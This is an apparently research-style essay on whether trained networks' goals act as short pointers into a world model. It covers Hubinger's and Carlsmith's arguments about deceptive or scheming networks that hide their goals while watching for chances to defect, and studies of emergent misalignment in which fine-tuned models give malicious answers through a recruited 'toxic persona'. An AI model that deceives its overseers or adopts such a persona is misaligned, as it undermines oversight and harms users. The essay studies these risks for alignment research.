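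The address 125,355 isn't much longer than the address 15, though. In binary, 15 takes 4 bits and 125,355 takes 17. If each address also has to mark its own end, a standard code that Grünwald and Vitányi describe takes 9 bits for 15 and 25 for 125,355. The two concepts differ by 9,977 parameters, but their addresses differ by only 13 or 16 bits, depending on the code. In a numbered list of N concepts, no concept needs an address much longer than log₂ N bits, however complex it is.

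Carlsmith also doubts that concepts that are easy to represent would tend to be easy to point at. The database picture depends on a particular account of how a network stores and looks up its concepts, and even then someone would have to explain the link. Coding theory suggests that the length of a pointer would instead depend on how often the concept is used. To keep messages short on average, a code should give a symbol with probability p about log₂(1/p) bits, so that common symbols get short code words whatever they stand for. A concept that the network used once in a thousand references would get about 10 bits, and one that it used once in a million about 20. If networks do anything similar, honesty might have a shorter address than many concepts with much simpler content. In Carlsmith's human example, hydrogen is simple in physics, but people probably find "threat" easier to think about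 because threats mattered more to their ancestors.

A more serious version of the objection is that the intended goal may not be an entry in the list. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues agree that the right measure is roughly a goal's complexity given a good world model. They argue that predicting the next word is almost trivial by that measure, since nearly all the difficulty lies in modelling the world, but that satisfying human preferences is much more complex, because even with a perfect world model the goal has to specify how to compute preferences from basic facts about reality. A pointer would be shorter than a full account of human preferences, but they think it might still need many bits to locate those preferences in the world model.

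The number of bits a pointer needs depends on the world model. If the model consisted only of physics, the pointer would have to specify which collections of particles are people and which of their properties count as preferences. If the model already had a concept of what people want, as language models seem to, an ordinary address might be enough. The chain rule allows for both cases, because K(g | W*) can be large or small for the same goal depending on W. The figure of 25 bits therefore applies to a goal that matches an existing concept. If the network's nearest concept differs slightly from what its developers intended, the correction takes extra bits, and we can't work out how many by counting concepts.

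Deceptive goals can have the same problem. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a network that only predicts text needs a specification of which data source it is predicting, for example when several sources would fit or nobody is collecting data any more. But a network with a hidden goal of making paperclips also needs a specification of what counts as a paperclip in every situation it might consider. They conclude that the comparison depends on the relative complexity of these two specifications.

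### The answer depends on the language

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Wabi-sabi, for example, is simple in a language that has a built-in command for it and complex in one that doesn't. The usual reply is that any general-purpose language can run programs written in any other using a translator, so an object's complexities in the two languages differ by at most the length of the translator, which doesn't depend on the object. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore treat complexity as an objective property of the object, up to a constant.

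The constant hardly matters for very large objects, but for pointers it could matter more than anything else. A translator of only 500 characters takes 4,000 bits, while the addresses of pleasure and wabi-sabi differed by 13 bits. Carlsmith says he isn't sure when such constants matter for arguments about goals. It seems clear that they can here, because changing the language could reverse the order of any two short pointers.

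If we choose the language to suit our expectations, we also can't use an intuitive sense of simplicity to work out which goals training is likely to produce. Every efficient code corresponds to a set of probabilities, in which a code word of length l has probability 2^(−l). As Belrose and Pope argue, if "simple" means short in a language that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then "simple" just means "likely". Carlsmith illustrates the distinction between likely and simple with a murder in a town of a thousand people. "The murderer is a man" may be more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", but we can't infer from that whether the man himself is simple.

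The central result mostly holds in any language. There are at most 2^(b+1) − 1 descriptions of b bits or fewer, so a limit on length always limits the number of goals. No self-delimiting code can give N concepts an average address shorter than log₂ N, if the average counts each concept equally. Changing the language moves the ceiling on a goal's complexity by a constant, which is negligible next to a world model of billions of bits. But it also changes which goals have short pointers. The relevant language is whatever system the network itself uses to connect concepts to actions, and we would have to study the network to find out which goals have short pointers in that system.

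### Parameters are not bits of a program

Gradient descent adjusts a fixed number of parameters and doesn't search through programs of different lengths. Carlsmith therefore separates two measures that people often confuse. One, which Hubinger uses, is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python. The other is the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. Carlsmith generally prefers to count parameters, because this avoids an arbitrary choice of language and measures a resource that training has to allocate. He also points out that rewriting assumes the network carries out some algorithm more abstract than the network itself, which might not be true of a very messy network.

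The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a concept is a direction in the activations of a layer with 10,000 neurons. To respond to that concept, a later part of the network might need one weight per neuron, or 10,000 weights, whereas picking the concept from a list would take a 25-bit address. Carlsmith's assumption of one parameter per bit would then be far too low.

However, a connection to any other direction in the same layer would also take 10,000 weights, so a goal of pleasure would need as many as a goal of wabi-sabi. And 10,000 weights are only a hundred-millionth of a trillion-parameter network. Carlsmith also expects training could reuse many of the parameters that already represent a concept when it turns that concept into a goal, although experiments would be needed to find out how much of the network has to change in practice.

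The gap between the measures weakens the count of possible goals. Ten thousand weights can take far more than 34 million settings, and most of those settings would specify a direction that matches no particular concept. If a network can pursue such directions too, its goal doesn't have to be on any list of concepts. The pointer is guaranteed to be short only if the goal must come from a fixed set.

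### Does training favour short descriptions?

Even with an agreed measure, training might not prefer goals that score well on it. The argument for such a preference that Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a network that uses fewer parameters for one purpose has more left for others, which should increase its reward. He also mentions work by Mingard suggesting that untrained networks with random weights are more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones. But he is cautious about the Levin bound, a theoretical result that seems to explain this, under which the probability of a function f is at most about 2^(−K(f)). From the summary he had seen, the bound looked nearly trivial, because any code designed around those probabilities gives likely functions short descriptions.

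Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning predicts that networks will fail on new examples, and mostly they don't. A network could fit its training examples and then do something very simple everywhere else, such as always giving the same answer, and training that favoured simplicity in that sense would favour such networks. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training examples and then switching to an unrelated function doesn't seem simple to him. This seems right, since a program for such a network would need extra instructions for when to switch.

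Belrose and Pope's other example is more relevant to counting goals. A network learning to add four-digit numbers has 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign answers to problems. Researchers trained networks on 992 problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those problems get almost everything else wrong, yet the networks learned to add correctly on problems they had not seen. Belrose and Pope also describe experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples. The weights of these networks were often close to those of networks that did well, so ordinary training avoids bad solutions even when they are nearby. Likewise, counting the goals that fit a network's behaviour doesn't tell us which one training will produce.

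The number of possible goals is limited if the network's pointer is short, whether or not training prefers short pointers. The size of a list limits the length of an address in it, but if the pointer is a longer description, nothing limits its length unless training favours brevity. Pointers of up to 100 bits could pick out about 2.5 × 10³⁰ goals, far too many to search one by one.

Whether Carlsmith's 50 bits are few or many also depends on how strongly training favours brevity. If simplicity matters because it frees up parameters, 50 bits are negligible in a network with a trillion parameters. But if training selects networks as if at random, with each extra bit halving the chance of being selected, a goal that takes 50 more bits is about 10¹⁵ times less likely. Even the 13 bits between pleasure and wabi-sabi would change the odds by a factor of 8,192. Hubinger seems to have something like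 this in mind when he describes alignment as some number of bits "underwater". He thinks a gap of 10 bits might be easy to close, whereas 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training, and he doesn't claim to know which is closer. Carlsmith explicitly declines to assume that a network's probability follows its simplicity in this way.

### Do deceptive goals win by being simpler?

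Hubinger argues that if training mainly favours simplicity, it should eventually favour deception as the intended goal gets more complex, because the intended goal then takes more bits to store or point to, while a deceptive network's simple goal takes the same number. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues add that the argument requires a pointer to the intended goal to take many more bits than a simple long-term goal, and that it is much weaker for networks trained only to predict. Carlsmith accepts that deceptive networks can probably have simpler goals, but he thinks the advantage is very small once both kinds of network have a good world model. In *Scheming AIs* he guesses that it is substantially smaller than the disadvantage of the extra reasoning deception requires, such as working out why good behaviour serves the hidden goal and watching for chances to stop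 behaving well. He still put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system somewhat above human level that understood its own situation and had gone through standard training, mainly because so many different goals could motivate scheming.

The arithmetic supports Carlsmith if the network already has a concept close to the intended goal and simplicity matters only because parameters are scarce. If either condition fails, Hubinger's argument could still work. In Carlsmith's database, the intended goal might be entry 12,634 and some deceptive goal among the first 100. The intended goal's address would then take 14 bits and the deceptive goal's at most 7. A 7-bit difference is a negligible share of the network, but if each extra bit halves a goal's probability, it makes the deceptive goal 128 times as likely as the intended one.

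Carlsmith also observes that if training strongly favoured short pointers, it should produce the simplest long-term goal available, even one with no connection to the training tasks. If "maximise hydrogen" had the shortest pointer, a network trained to collect gold coins should end up with that goal. He finds this hard to believe, and most accounts of deceptive networks give them goals that grew out of training, such as collecting gold forever. One could reply that training shortens the pointers to concepts it uses often, but this should also shorten the pointers to the intended goal and the reward, which training uses more than almost anything else.

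## Experiments on how training redirects a network

Experiments can help settle whether training favours short pointers, which argument alone can't do, by measuring how small a change is enough to redirect a trained network. If the network already contains most of what a new behaviour needs, a small change should be enough. Experiments can also show, less directly, whether training switches on a representation that the network already has (recruitment) or builds a new one (construction). Connecting a network's choices to a concept in its world model would be recruitment.

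### Low-rank adapters and a 26-byte update

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a network. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that leaves each weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. Training then sets r(d + k) numbers instead of dk, and the change to W has at most r independent directions, where r is the adapter's rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning sets about 16.8 million numbers and a rank-1 adapter sets 8,192. Adapters across the whole network still total at least 3 million numbers for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.

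Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower with a method they call TinyLoRA. It starts from a standard decomposition that approximates W as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain the directions in which W acts most strongly and Σ contains the strengths. The update is

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The P matrices are small, random and fixed. Training sets only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so a whole network can have as few as one trained number.

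Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, was trained on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers of 16 bits each, or 26 bytes in total. Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, reached only 83% with 13 numbers. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%.

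Morris and colleagues explain the gap by what the model has to learn under each method. A worked solution contains a lot of incidental wording, and nothing in it marks which parts matter, so supervised training pushes the model to learn all of it. In reinforcement learning, the only useful information is whether each attempt was right. The run had 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the data, so this information totals at most 90,000 bits.

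They also found that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family needed smaller updates to get within 5% of the performance of full fine-tuning. The pointer view would predict this, because a model that knows more has more to refer to. But some of the trend may arise because larger models start closer to their final score. In another set of results in the same paper, full fine-tuning raises the 7B model's GSM8K score from 88.2% to 91.7%, so the model has 96% of its final score before fine-tuning. The 3B model goes from 76.0% to 87.0%, so it starts with only 87%.

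The 88.2% figure also makes the main gain look less certain. Morris and colleagues took it from earlier work, which may have prompted or scored the model differently. The gain is clearer on harder problems. Averaged over six maths tests, training 13 numbers raised the 7B model's score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

### What the 26 bytes limit

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take 208 bits. Anyone who has the old weights, the random matrices and the update rule can rebuild the new network from those 208 bits. In the notation of conditional complexity,

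K(new weights | old weights) ≤ 208 + c

where c is the length of a program that applies the update rule and generates the random matrices. This program could easily be longer than 208 bits, but it is the same for every update of this kind. With the set-up fixed, training could produce at most 2²⁰⁸ different networks, or about 4 × 10⁶². That is far too many to search, but it is a tiny fraction of what full fine-tuning could produce, since the model's weights take about 122 billion bits.

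If an update like this changed a network's goal, any method that can work out a goal from a network's weights could work out the new one from the old weights and 208 more bits, plus a constant. This bound resembles the earlier one on a pointer, except that the old weights contain the network's skills and previous goal as well as its world model. The bound doesn't imply that the change is in one place, because thirteen shared numbers can alter matrices throughout the network.

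However, getting better at arithmetic did not give Qwen a new goal, since it tried to solve word problems both before and after training. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers with more working. They also mention evidence that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers to do equally well, and barely improved with fewer than five. All the experiments were on maths.

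### Choosing among options the network already had

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, studied what reinforcement learning changes in a model's answers. They used four pairs of models, each a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning on maths. The base model solved problems from the MATH-500 test, and at every token (a word or part of a word) they recorded which token the trained version would have ranked highest.

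The two models' top-ranked tokens differed at only 1% to 4% of positions. At almost all of these, the trained model's top token was among the base model's five most likely, and on average it ranked about second. It fell outside the base model's top five at 0.01% to 0.12% of all positions. The disagreements were concentrated where the base model's predictions were uncertain.

When the researchers replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed, the base model necessarily matched the trained model's accuracy exactly, because the resulting text was what the trained model would have written. A more informative test used the base model's uncertainty to decide where to swap tokens. With between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens replaced, the base model matched the trained model in one pair and recovered much of the accuracy gain from training in the others.

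Akgül and colleagues then tried to get the same gain without reinforcement learning. They trained a small adapter on 50 problems that the base model solved only some of the time, and adjusted the model's choices only at uncertain positions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 58.6% to 70.6%, compared with 65.6% and 73.2% for two versions trained with full reinforcement learning. They conclude that reinforcement learning for maths mostly selects among solutions the base model could already produce. They also cite Yue and colleagues, who found that base models solved more problems than models trained with reinforcement learning when both had many attempts.

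This fits the idea that training redirects what is already there, but choices between tokens are very different from goals. If training changes 2% of the tokens in a 1,000-token answer, it changes 20 tokens. With five options for each, there are about 10¹⁴ combinations, and the base model might never have produced most of them. An agent with a new goal might also differ from its predecessor at only a few decisions, each time making a choice that its predecessor had given a high probability.

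### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

Emergent misalignment looks more like a change of goal. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. One model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

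Wang and colleagues also found broad misalignment when they used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward carries far less information than a set of example answers, so they suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. They also cite experiments by Turner and colleagues in which a small change to the weights, a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix, was enough to produce it. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, such an adapter would contain 10,000 numbers, about as many as it might take to connect part of a network to one direction in a wide layer.

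To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to extract a dictionary of 2.1 million features from the model's activations. They took the 1,000 features whose activity increased most after fine-tuning and tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. Ten features stood out in these tests. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned.

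Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned in pre-training to represent many kinds of character. A character who gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, so strengthening that character reduces the loss, but it also strengthens the character's other behaviour. This would be recruitment, and picking one feature from 2.1 million takes only 21 bits. Recruitment would also explain why the change was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%.

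But no single feature accounted for the whole effect. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, though steering with other features did produce factual errors. Different datasets also produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, and none matched the effect of any one feature. If fine-tuning set a pointer here, the pointer was probably a weighted combination of several features.

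The method is also biased towards finding recruitment, because Wang and colleagues built their dictionary of features from pre-training data and then applied it to the fine-tuned models. The dictionary could show existing features becoming more active, but it had no entries for features that formed during fine-tuning. The researchers note that their fine-tuning was brief and that longer training might require different tools.

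In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) found that an old dictionary stopped working after ordinary fine-tuning trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify images. Only 19% of the features that had been active were still active, and the dictionary reconstructed the model's activations less accurately than guessing zero for every value. Similarity between the old and new representations also fell from 1.00 to 0.40 on a measure that ignores rotations, so a rotation alone doesn't explain the failure.

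Morelli and colleagues also trained CLIP with a penalty for activating previously inactive features. This version classified images at least as well as the best existing methods, including on unusual kinds of image. The old features were therefore good enough for the task, but ordinary training replaced most of them. This suggests that training doesn't always reuse a network's existing features, even when they are sufficient.

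For emergent misalignment, the evidence for recruitment now goes beyond GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Steering an aligned model with a single feature raised the rate to as much as 62%, and steering misaligned models lowered it to about 1% in the best cases. Steering with features chosen at random from those that had shifted most had almost no effect.

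The researchers had picked about 30 promising features per model based on their descriptions, but steering with only a fifth of these produced misalignment. The amount by which fine-tuning had strengthened a feature didn't predict how well steering with it worked. They also couldn't reliably activate the features with ordinary text. They searched a million web documents for those that activated the harmful features most, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did.

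Steering can also mislead researchers about how a network normally works, because a strong enough push along a direction can produce a behaviour even if the network normally produces it in another way. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared the size of steering vectors with the changes that occur naturally when a model switches between tasks. The vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the typical natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as large in a Llama model. Vectors of natural size had little effect.

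### When training recruits a persona and when it doesn't

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code in two ways, either with low-rank adapters or by updating all its weights. They then asked the resulting models eight open questions unrelated to code. With rank-32 adapters, 3.4% of the answers were coherent and misaligned. After full fine-tuning, 0.3% were, and longer training or a different learning rate didn't change this much. The difference persisted when they repeated the training with four random seeds.

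They computed a persona direction without a feature dictionary, by subtracting the model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones. They then measured the cosine between this direction and the change that fine-tuning made to the model's activations. A cosine of 1 would mean that the two pointed the same way, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that they pointed opposite ways. The cosine was +0.11 for the adapters and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Both values are small, but random directions gave about 0.

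The persona direction existed before fine-tuning. In the base model, which had only been pre-trained, it ranked a misaligned text above an aligned one about 89% of the time. The adapters' weight changes lay along this direction 3.7 times as much as chance would predict, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning.

Drake and Eberstadt propose that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it relies on a persona that makes insecure code somewhat more likely. With more capacity, training builds the separate skill without relying on the persona. The results at different ranks support this. Misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, while the model wrote insecure code more often, though the increase wasn't steady. Checkpoints saved during full fine-tuning showed no early misalignment that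 later training removed.

They also measured how the training loss changes when the activations move towards the persona. Before fine-tuning, this movement reduced the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52. After full fine-tuning, the slope was −0.004, so moving towards the persona no longer helped. However, the starting slope on secure code was −0.37, so most of the initial benefit was unrelated to security flaws. Only the remaining difference of 0.15 supports the idea that the persona is a shortcut to insecure code in particular.

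To test whether the direction can cause misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt added it to another model that shared only its pre-training with the source. Misaligned answers rose to an average of 2.83% over three seeds, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. They left out a fourth seed because it had produced only one misaligned answer, too few to calculate a direction.

The opposite test was ablation, which removes a direction from the activations as the model runs. The code-trained model had almost no misalignment to remove after full fine-tuning, so the test used a model that full fine-tuning on bad medical advice had made broadly misaligned. Removing this model's own persona direction cut misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%. Removing a random direction left the rate near 22%, and removing the persona direction found in the code experiments didn't eliminate the misalignment either.

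The last result suggests that "the misaligned persona" is a family of loosely related representations, and that fine-tuning on different data draws on different members. After a correction for the uneven spread of activations, the directions for code and medical advice had a cosine of 0.27. Other pairs, which included risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. Repeating the code training with different seeds gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so random variation between runs can't explain the low values.

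### Pushing on the direction during training

Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7B model away from an existing persona while training it on bad medical advice. This raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24% to 50%, with a similar increase in all three seeds. When they steered away from random directions instead, the rate was between 15% and 19%. If recruitment simply meant pointing a network at an existing persona, steering away from that persona should have prevented misalignment.

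They also tried the reverse, steering a model towards the persona while it learned to write insecure code. This produced no more misalignment than random steering. They conclude that moving a network along one direction isn't enough to install the behaviour.

Both results make sense if training compensates for whatever the experimenters add or subtract. Suppose the loss is lowest when the activations contain 5 units of the persona direction. If the experimenters subtract 3 units throughout training, the weights have to supply 8, and all 8 remain once the subtraction stops. If the experimenters add 5 units, the weights don't have to supply any. Drake and Eberstadt offer the same kind of explanation for the increase and cite earlier work by Chen and colleagues, in which adding a persona during training prevented a model from acquiring it. If this explanation is right, the medical result is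 evidence that training uses the direction, but it also shows that an auditor can't redirect a network just by holding it to a chosen direction while it learns.

The experiment on steering towards the persona is weaker evidence. It used one seed and a 7B model, and at that size even low-rank training on insecure code causes little misalignment.

The structure of the medical model's weights gives a stronger reason to doubt a simple pointer. Drake and Eberstadt rebuilt the model's fine-tuning update from its strongest components, adding more at each step. Misalignment returned gradually rather than all at once with the first few components. The changes from full fine-tuning were spread over many directions, so they don't look like one new connection to one old concept.

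Blocking the persona did reduce misalignment from training on insecure code. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the persona direction during low-rank training and restored it afterwards, 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. Changing the wording to present the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that someone had asked for worked better, reducing misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero. The persona is presumably less useful for predicting such code when an ordinary, helpful assistant would also write it. These comparisons used one seed per condition.

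It is also unclear which models recruit a persona. Low-rank training on insecure code had little effect on Qwen models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to write about twice as much insecure code, yet only 1.7% of its answers were misaligned, against 0.5% for the comparison model. Full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o in Wang and colleagues' experiments but left Qwen2.5-32B almost unaffected. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may be more closely related to misalignment in GPT-4o's representations, but they could not measure this.

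### Is a persona a goal?

A persona might not be a goal. These experiments score a model's answers to questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A model can answer like a villain without making choices to bring about any particular outcome, much as an actor can. Wang and colleagues describe the toxic persona's answers as those of a comically evil character. The sarcasm features they found seem even less like goals, since sarcasm is a manner of speaking and doesn't rank outcomes.

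Personas could still contain goals. Vetter and colleagues found that most of the features that cause misalignment involve pursuing power and control. A network that acts as a certain character would act on that character's goals, and "whatever this character wants" is a description in the same sense as "whatever the grader rewards". Answers to eight questions can't show that a persona works this way. Researchers would have to give the model tasks with several steps and check whether it keeps working towards the same outcomes when the obvious route is blocked.

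### Editing the targets and plans of agents

Agents that plan offer a more direct test, because their goals are visible in what they do. Mini and colleagues could send the agent to a different part of the maze by changing one activation in the maze-solving network from 2023, but the edit worked less well the further the chosen square was from the route to the top-right corner. The agent also sometimes ignored the edited location, so its preference for the corner seems to have survived the edit.

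In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) later studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Its designers had not given it an explicit world model. For each square of the board, simple probes could read from the agent's activations whether it was going to step there and from which side, and whether it was going to push a box off that square and in which direction. Together these predictions formed a plan. The plans improved when the researchers made the agent wait a few steps before moving.

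Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's plans in levels they had built with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the direction for "never step here" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction for stepping onto the long route to the activations for its first square. The agent then took the long route to solve the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random directions of similar size. Similar edits to the route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions.

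The agent was still solving the puzzle, so these edits changed its plan but not its goal. They show that the agent used its predictions to choose its moves, which meets the causal condition for a world model.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains in more detail how a Sokoban network builds its plans. Certain channels store future moves, and the connections between them encode how each move changes a position. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it.

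In this network, the knowledge of how moves work is at least partly separate from the places where planning starts and ends. That looks something like a goal slot, since the same connections can plan a route to a target anywhere on the board. But the slot holds a location, which the network reads from the input, and doesn't determine what makes a square count as a target. To change that, an experimenter would have to make the network treat something else, such as an empty corner, as a place where boxes belong.

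Language models can also carry information about goals and plans in their activations. Arghal and colleagues found that before GPT-OSS-20B reasoned about a maze, its activations preserved the maze's layout and some longer-term plans. After it had reasoned, the activations mostly held information about the next move. An experimenter who looked only at the later activations might miss the longer-term plans.

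*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to locate goals in particular attention heads, the parts of a language model that fetch information from earlier in the text. Each head uses a query, which determines what it looks for, to search a set of keys, and returns the values that go with the matching keys. The experiments separately transplant these parts from one run of the model into another. Replacing the query changes what the head looks for, much like changing a pointer, while replacing the keys and values changes what it finds, much like changing what the pointer refers to.

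The transplants can steer a model that is starting afresh towards a chosen sub-goal. This sub-goal is one step in a task the prompt sets, and the model may hold it only until that step is done. A goal that came from training and persists across prompts could be stored quite differently, for example in the weights that produce a head's queries.

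## What a pointer refers to, and how that can change

If a network's goal is a pointer, learning can change which outcomes the network prefers even if the pointer stays the same. For the agent that stopped collecting washers, this change was an improvement. But new knowledge can also raise questions about what the old concept covers that never came up before, and the pointer doesn't determine the answers.

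### One pointer to diamond

Suppose an agent's goal is to have as much diamond as possible, but its world model doesn't yet include atoms and represents diamond as a hard, clear, brilliant stone. Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015) uses diamond in a similar problem because it seems to have a precise physical definition. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* measures the amount of diamond by the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms.

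Now the agent learns that diamond consists of carbon, and later that carbon atoms come in several weights, called isotopes. Nearly all natural carbon is carbon-12. Carbon-14 has two extra neutrons and is about a sixth heavier, but it forms the same chemical bonds. Suppose the agent has to choose between 10 kg of mined diamond, 11 kg of diamond made from carbon-14, and 50 kg of cubic zirconia, a clear artificial stone that contains no carbon. How much diamond each pile contains depends on what the agent's concept has become:

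| What now counts as diamond | Mined diamond (10 kg) | Carbon-14 diamond (11 kg) | Cubic zirconia (50 kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hard, clear, brilliant stone, by weight | 10 kg | 11 kg | 50 kg |
| Carbon bound to four other carbons, by weight | 10 kg | 11 kg | 0 |
| The same, by number of atoms | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10²⁶ | 0 |
| The same, but only carbon-12, by weight | 9.9 kg | 0 | 0 |
| A basic substance that has no parts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

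Before the agent knew about atoms, all three piles looked like the same stuff to it, so it would have taken the 50 kg. Afterwards, it could prefer any of the three or have no preference. Two agents that both accept carbon-14 could still disagree, because "more diamond" could mean more weight or more atoms. The chemical definition also leaves some cases unclear. In lonsdaleite, a rare form of carbon that occurs in some meteorites, each atom has four carbon neighbours, as in diamond, but the crystal has a different pattern.

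The pointer's address is the same in every row. An auditor who knew the address and could read the current world model could work out the current ranking, but not what the network would bring about after learning more. An entry in a list of concepts therefore stands for a family of goals that start to differ only as the world model develops.

New physics is only the most dramatic way for a pointer's referent to change. Arbital notes that an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it discovered anything new about what diamond is. Language models already know about isotopes, so the questions still open for them concern other concepts. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that "helpfulness" becomes a different concept once AI-generated misinformation is common, and that retraining won't fix this because people express their new preferences in the old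 vocabulary. The claim about retraining seems too strong, since people do revise their vocabulary, but they may do so after a network has already had to act.

### Concepts that vanish or split

The bottom row of the table looks silly, but a badly designed agent could end up there. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines programmers who train a system to produce diamond and give it a tool for finding atoms in its world model. The system then develops a nuclear model, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool may find no carbon in it, so every outcome scores zero. If the system gives the nuclear model a probability of 0.999999, the expected value of an action a is

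0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × D(a)

where D(a) is the amount of diamond the action would produce if atoms were basic after all. Only the second term differs between actions, so the system bases every decision on a theory that it considers almost certainly false.

To avoid this, the agent has to find diamond again in its new model. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, if X turns out to consist of Y, the agent should value Y as it valued X. Someone who valued warmth for its own sake should go on valuing it after learning that heat is the motion of particles. The rule is less helpful when one concept turns out to cover two different things. If this person had lumped together the heat of a fire and the heat of chilli peppers, they couldn't learn from physics whether to go on valuing both. Consistency doesn't determine the answer either, since an agent that stopped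 caring about warmth would be just as consistent.

Carbon-14 is an example of splitting. The agent can learn from chemistry exactly how carbon-14 differs from carbon-12, but not whether the difference matters to its goal. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which people can debate even when they agree on all the facts about chimpanzee brains.

A commenter on the Arbital article objected that the whole difficulty comes from defining diamond by hand, and that whatever process taught an agent the concept could teach it again under new physics. This seems right about cases where a neural network might lose a concept. A language model has no hand-built atom detector, and it can go on representing diamonds as the stones jewellers sell even if its model of quarks changes. But relearning doesn't help when a concept splits, because the old examples fit several new concepts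 equally well.

### De Blanc's translation between world models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which Soares credits with introducing the problem, presents a formal way to carry a goal from one world model to another. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For each action a, a table Tᵃ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The goal U assigns a value to every state of the old model.

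To apply this goal to the new model, de Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, so φ(t | s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state t. The translated goal is

U′(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) U(t)

which averages the old values using those probabilities.

De Blanc chooses two maps, φ from the new model's states to the old model's and φ⁻¹ in the other direction, so that each model can stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as the new model. In symbols, φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ should be close to T₁ᵃ, where T₀ᵃ and T₁ᵃ are the old and new models' predictions for action a. Observations should match too, and so should predictions in the opposite direction. A computer search looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total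 mismatch.

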